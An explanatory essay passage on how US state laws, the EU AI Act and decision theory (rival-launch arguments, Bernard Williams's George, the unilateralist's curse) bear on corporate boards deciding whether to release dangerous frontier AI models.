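California and New York law define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping control. California's statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer's framework to describe the thresholds the developer uses to identify such risks and how it reviews its safeguards before a release. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change.

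The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) copies much of this wording. The governor signed it in March 2026 and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that before that, legislators cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a company's first violation and $3 million for later ones. These fines would be very small for a company that expected $2 billion a year from a model. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which Amodei says Anthropic helped to pass in early 2026. Anthropic lists all three states' laws as transparency measures, and says that transparency alone isn't enough for the most serious risks.

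These laws put duties on the company and contain little about its directors. California's law addresses directors most directly. Besides protecting whistleblowers, it requires large developers to give certain employees an anonymous way to report dangers. Developers must share these reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, but not share a report with anyone accused in it. In Europe, companies can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. One way to meet the code's section on responsibility is to have a board committee oversee the most serious risks.

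These laws deal far more with safety and disclosure than with moral questions. If the medicine-design model is general enough to count as a frontier model, California requires the company to assess the chance of an epidemic and publish a summary. The state sets no maximum risk for a launch. The company makes that moral judgment when it chooses its own threshold, which the state then requires it to follow. California's definition of catastrophe doesn't cover the campaign model, however many voters it manipulates. The EU Act covers more of this ground, because it bans some manipulative systems that cause significant harm and treats systems built to influence votes as high-risk. Neither law protects an AI system for its own sake, so a board that approves two million threatening conversations has no statute to guide it.

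### If a rival will launch anyway

Directors who want to refuse a launch will hear that refusing would change nothing, because a competitor would release something similar. Bostrom accepts the factual part of this argument, writing that if one company gives up the profit from a harmful product, another may supply it instead.

Suppose a launch would cause 100 more deaths than it prevented, and a rival would be 70% likely to release an equally dangerous model if the board refused. Refusing would then prevent 30 deaths on average. The possibility of a rival's release makes refusing less effective, but the launch would still be harmful, and the company's only certain gain from going first would be money.

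The calculation changes if the rival is more reckless. If its model would be twice as dangerous, refusing leads to 140 expected deaths and launching leads to 100, so the board has a reason to launch. This argument holds only if the launch would keep the rival's model off the market, but customers often use both companies' models. It also depends on the directors' belief that their company is the more careful one, and the rival's directors probably believe the same about theirs. A board that relies on this argument should ask someone outside the company to compare the two sets of safeguards.

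The philosopher Bernard Williams questioned whether such calculations could settle the matter. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), he described George, an unemployed chemist who is offered a job in a laboratory that works on chemical and biological weapons. If George turns it down, a more eager chemist will take it and push the research faster. Williams thought George had a special responsibility for his own actions that he didn't have for the other man's. A director can take this argument seriously and still think that avoiding personal involvement in harm doesn't justify 40 extra deaths.

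Companies can also try to change what their rivals do. In June 2026, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development if companies elsewhere joined an enforceable agreement, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). If every board would prefer a slower pace but none will slow down alone, such an agreement would let them all slow down together.

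### The unilateralist's curse

Competition isn't the only reason to coordinate. Suppose six companies can each release the same dangerous kind of model, and each board sincerely wants what is best for humanity. Each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that the release is safe. Every board gets it right with a probability of 0.9, so the chance that all six do is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. The chance that at least one approves the release is

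1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47%.

When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. They give the example of Thomas Austin, who had a dozen or two rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859, which many other people could have done but hadn't. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, begins from the similar problem of the winner's curse, in which an auction's winner may have paid too much, because everybody else thought the item was worth less.

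The 47% figure assumes the boards make their mistakes independently. In practice they read the same research and use many of the same tests, so they will often be wrong together. If they always made the same mistake, the chance would be only 10%. The true figure is presumably between the two, and it could be higher if the directors also want the money.

A board can allow for the unilateralist's curse without consulting other companies. It can ask how good the launch would look if every other board had seen the evidence and declined, and require a larger estimated benefit when more companies could launch. In one version of the paper's model, each of four decision-makers should go ahead only if the benefit looks at least as large as the typical error in their estimates. A director who learns that three competitors have held back a similar model should treat this as evidence against launching,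 not just as a commercial opportunity.

Sharing information would help more. If one company finds that its model can design a virus, the others should hear about it before they release their own models, although some details may be too dangerous to pass on. In 1974, American microbiologists paused certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where they discussed the dangers and agreed on guidelines for continuing.

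If the boards still disagree, they could vote and accept the result, even if some remain convinced that it is wrong. With the same independent 10% error rate, the chance that at least four of the six would wrongly approve the release is about 0.13%. If all six had to agree, and each had a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a good model, there would be a 47% chance that at least one would block it. A company that intends to launch whatever the others decide should probably not get a vote, since it would influence them without giving up anything itself.

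Bostrom and colleagues admit that unilateral action has often turned out well. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to their paper, relies on this concession. But Ellsberg gave the public information it could use to judge its government. An employee who reveals that a company has ignored safety warnings also informs the public, whereas a board that releases a dangerous model leaves the public to live with the board's decision.

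Competitors who agree to hold back products may break antitrust law, so they would probably need the government's permission. They should want the government involved anyway, because six boards together are accountable to few more of the people at risk than one board is. Persuasion's *The Case for AI Regulation* argues that neither one self-interested company nor "a hand-picked corporate consortium" can be trusted to get AI right. The boards could send their votes and reasons to a public regulator with the power to block the release. The regulator would learn which companies had doubts, and it could still refuse a model that all six wanted to launch.
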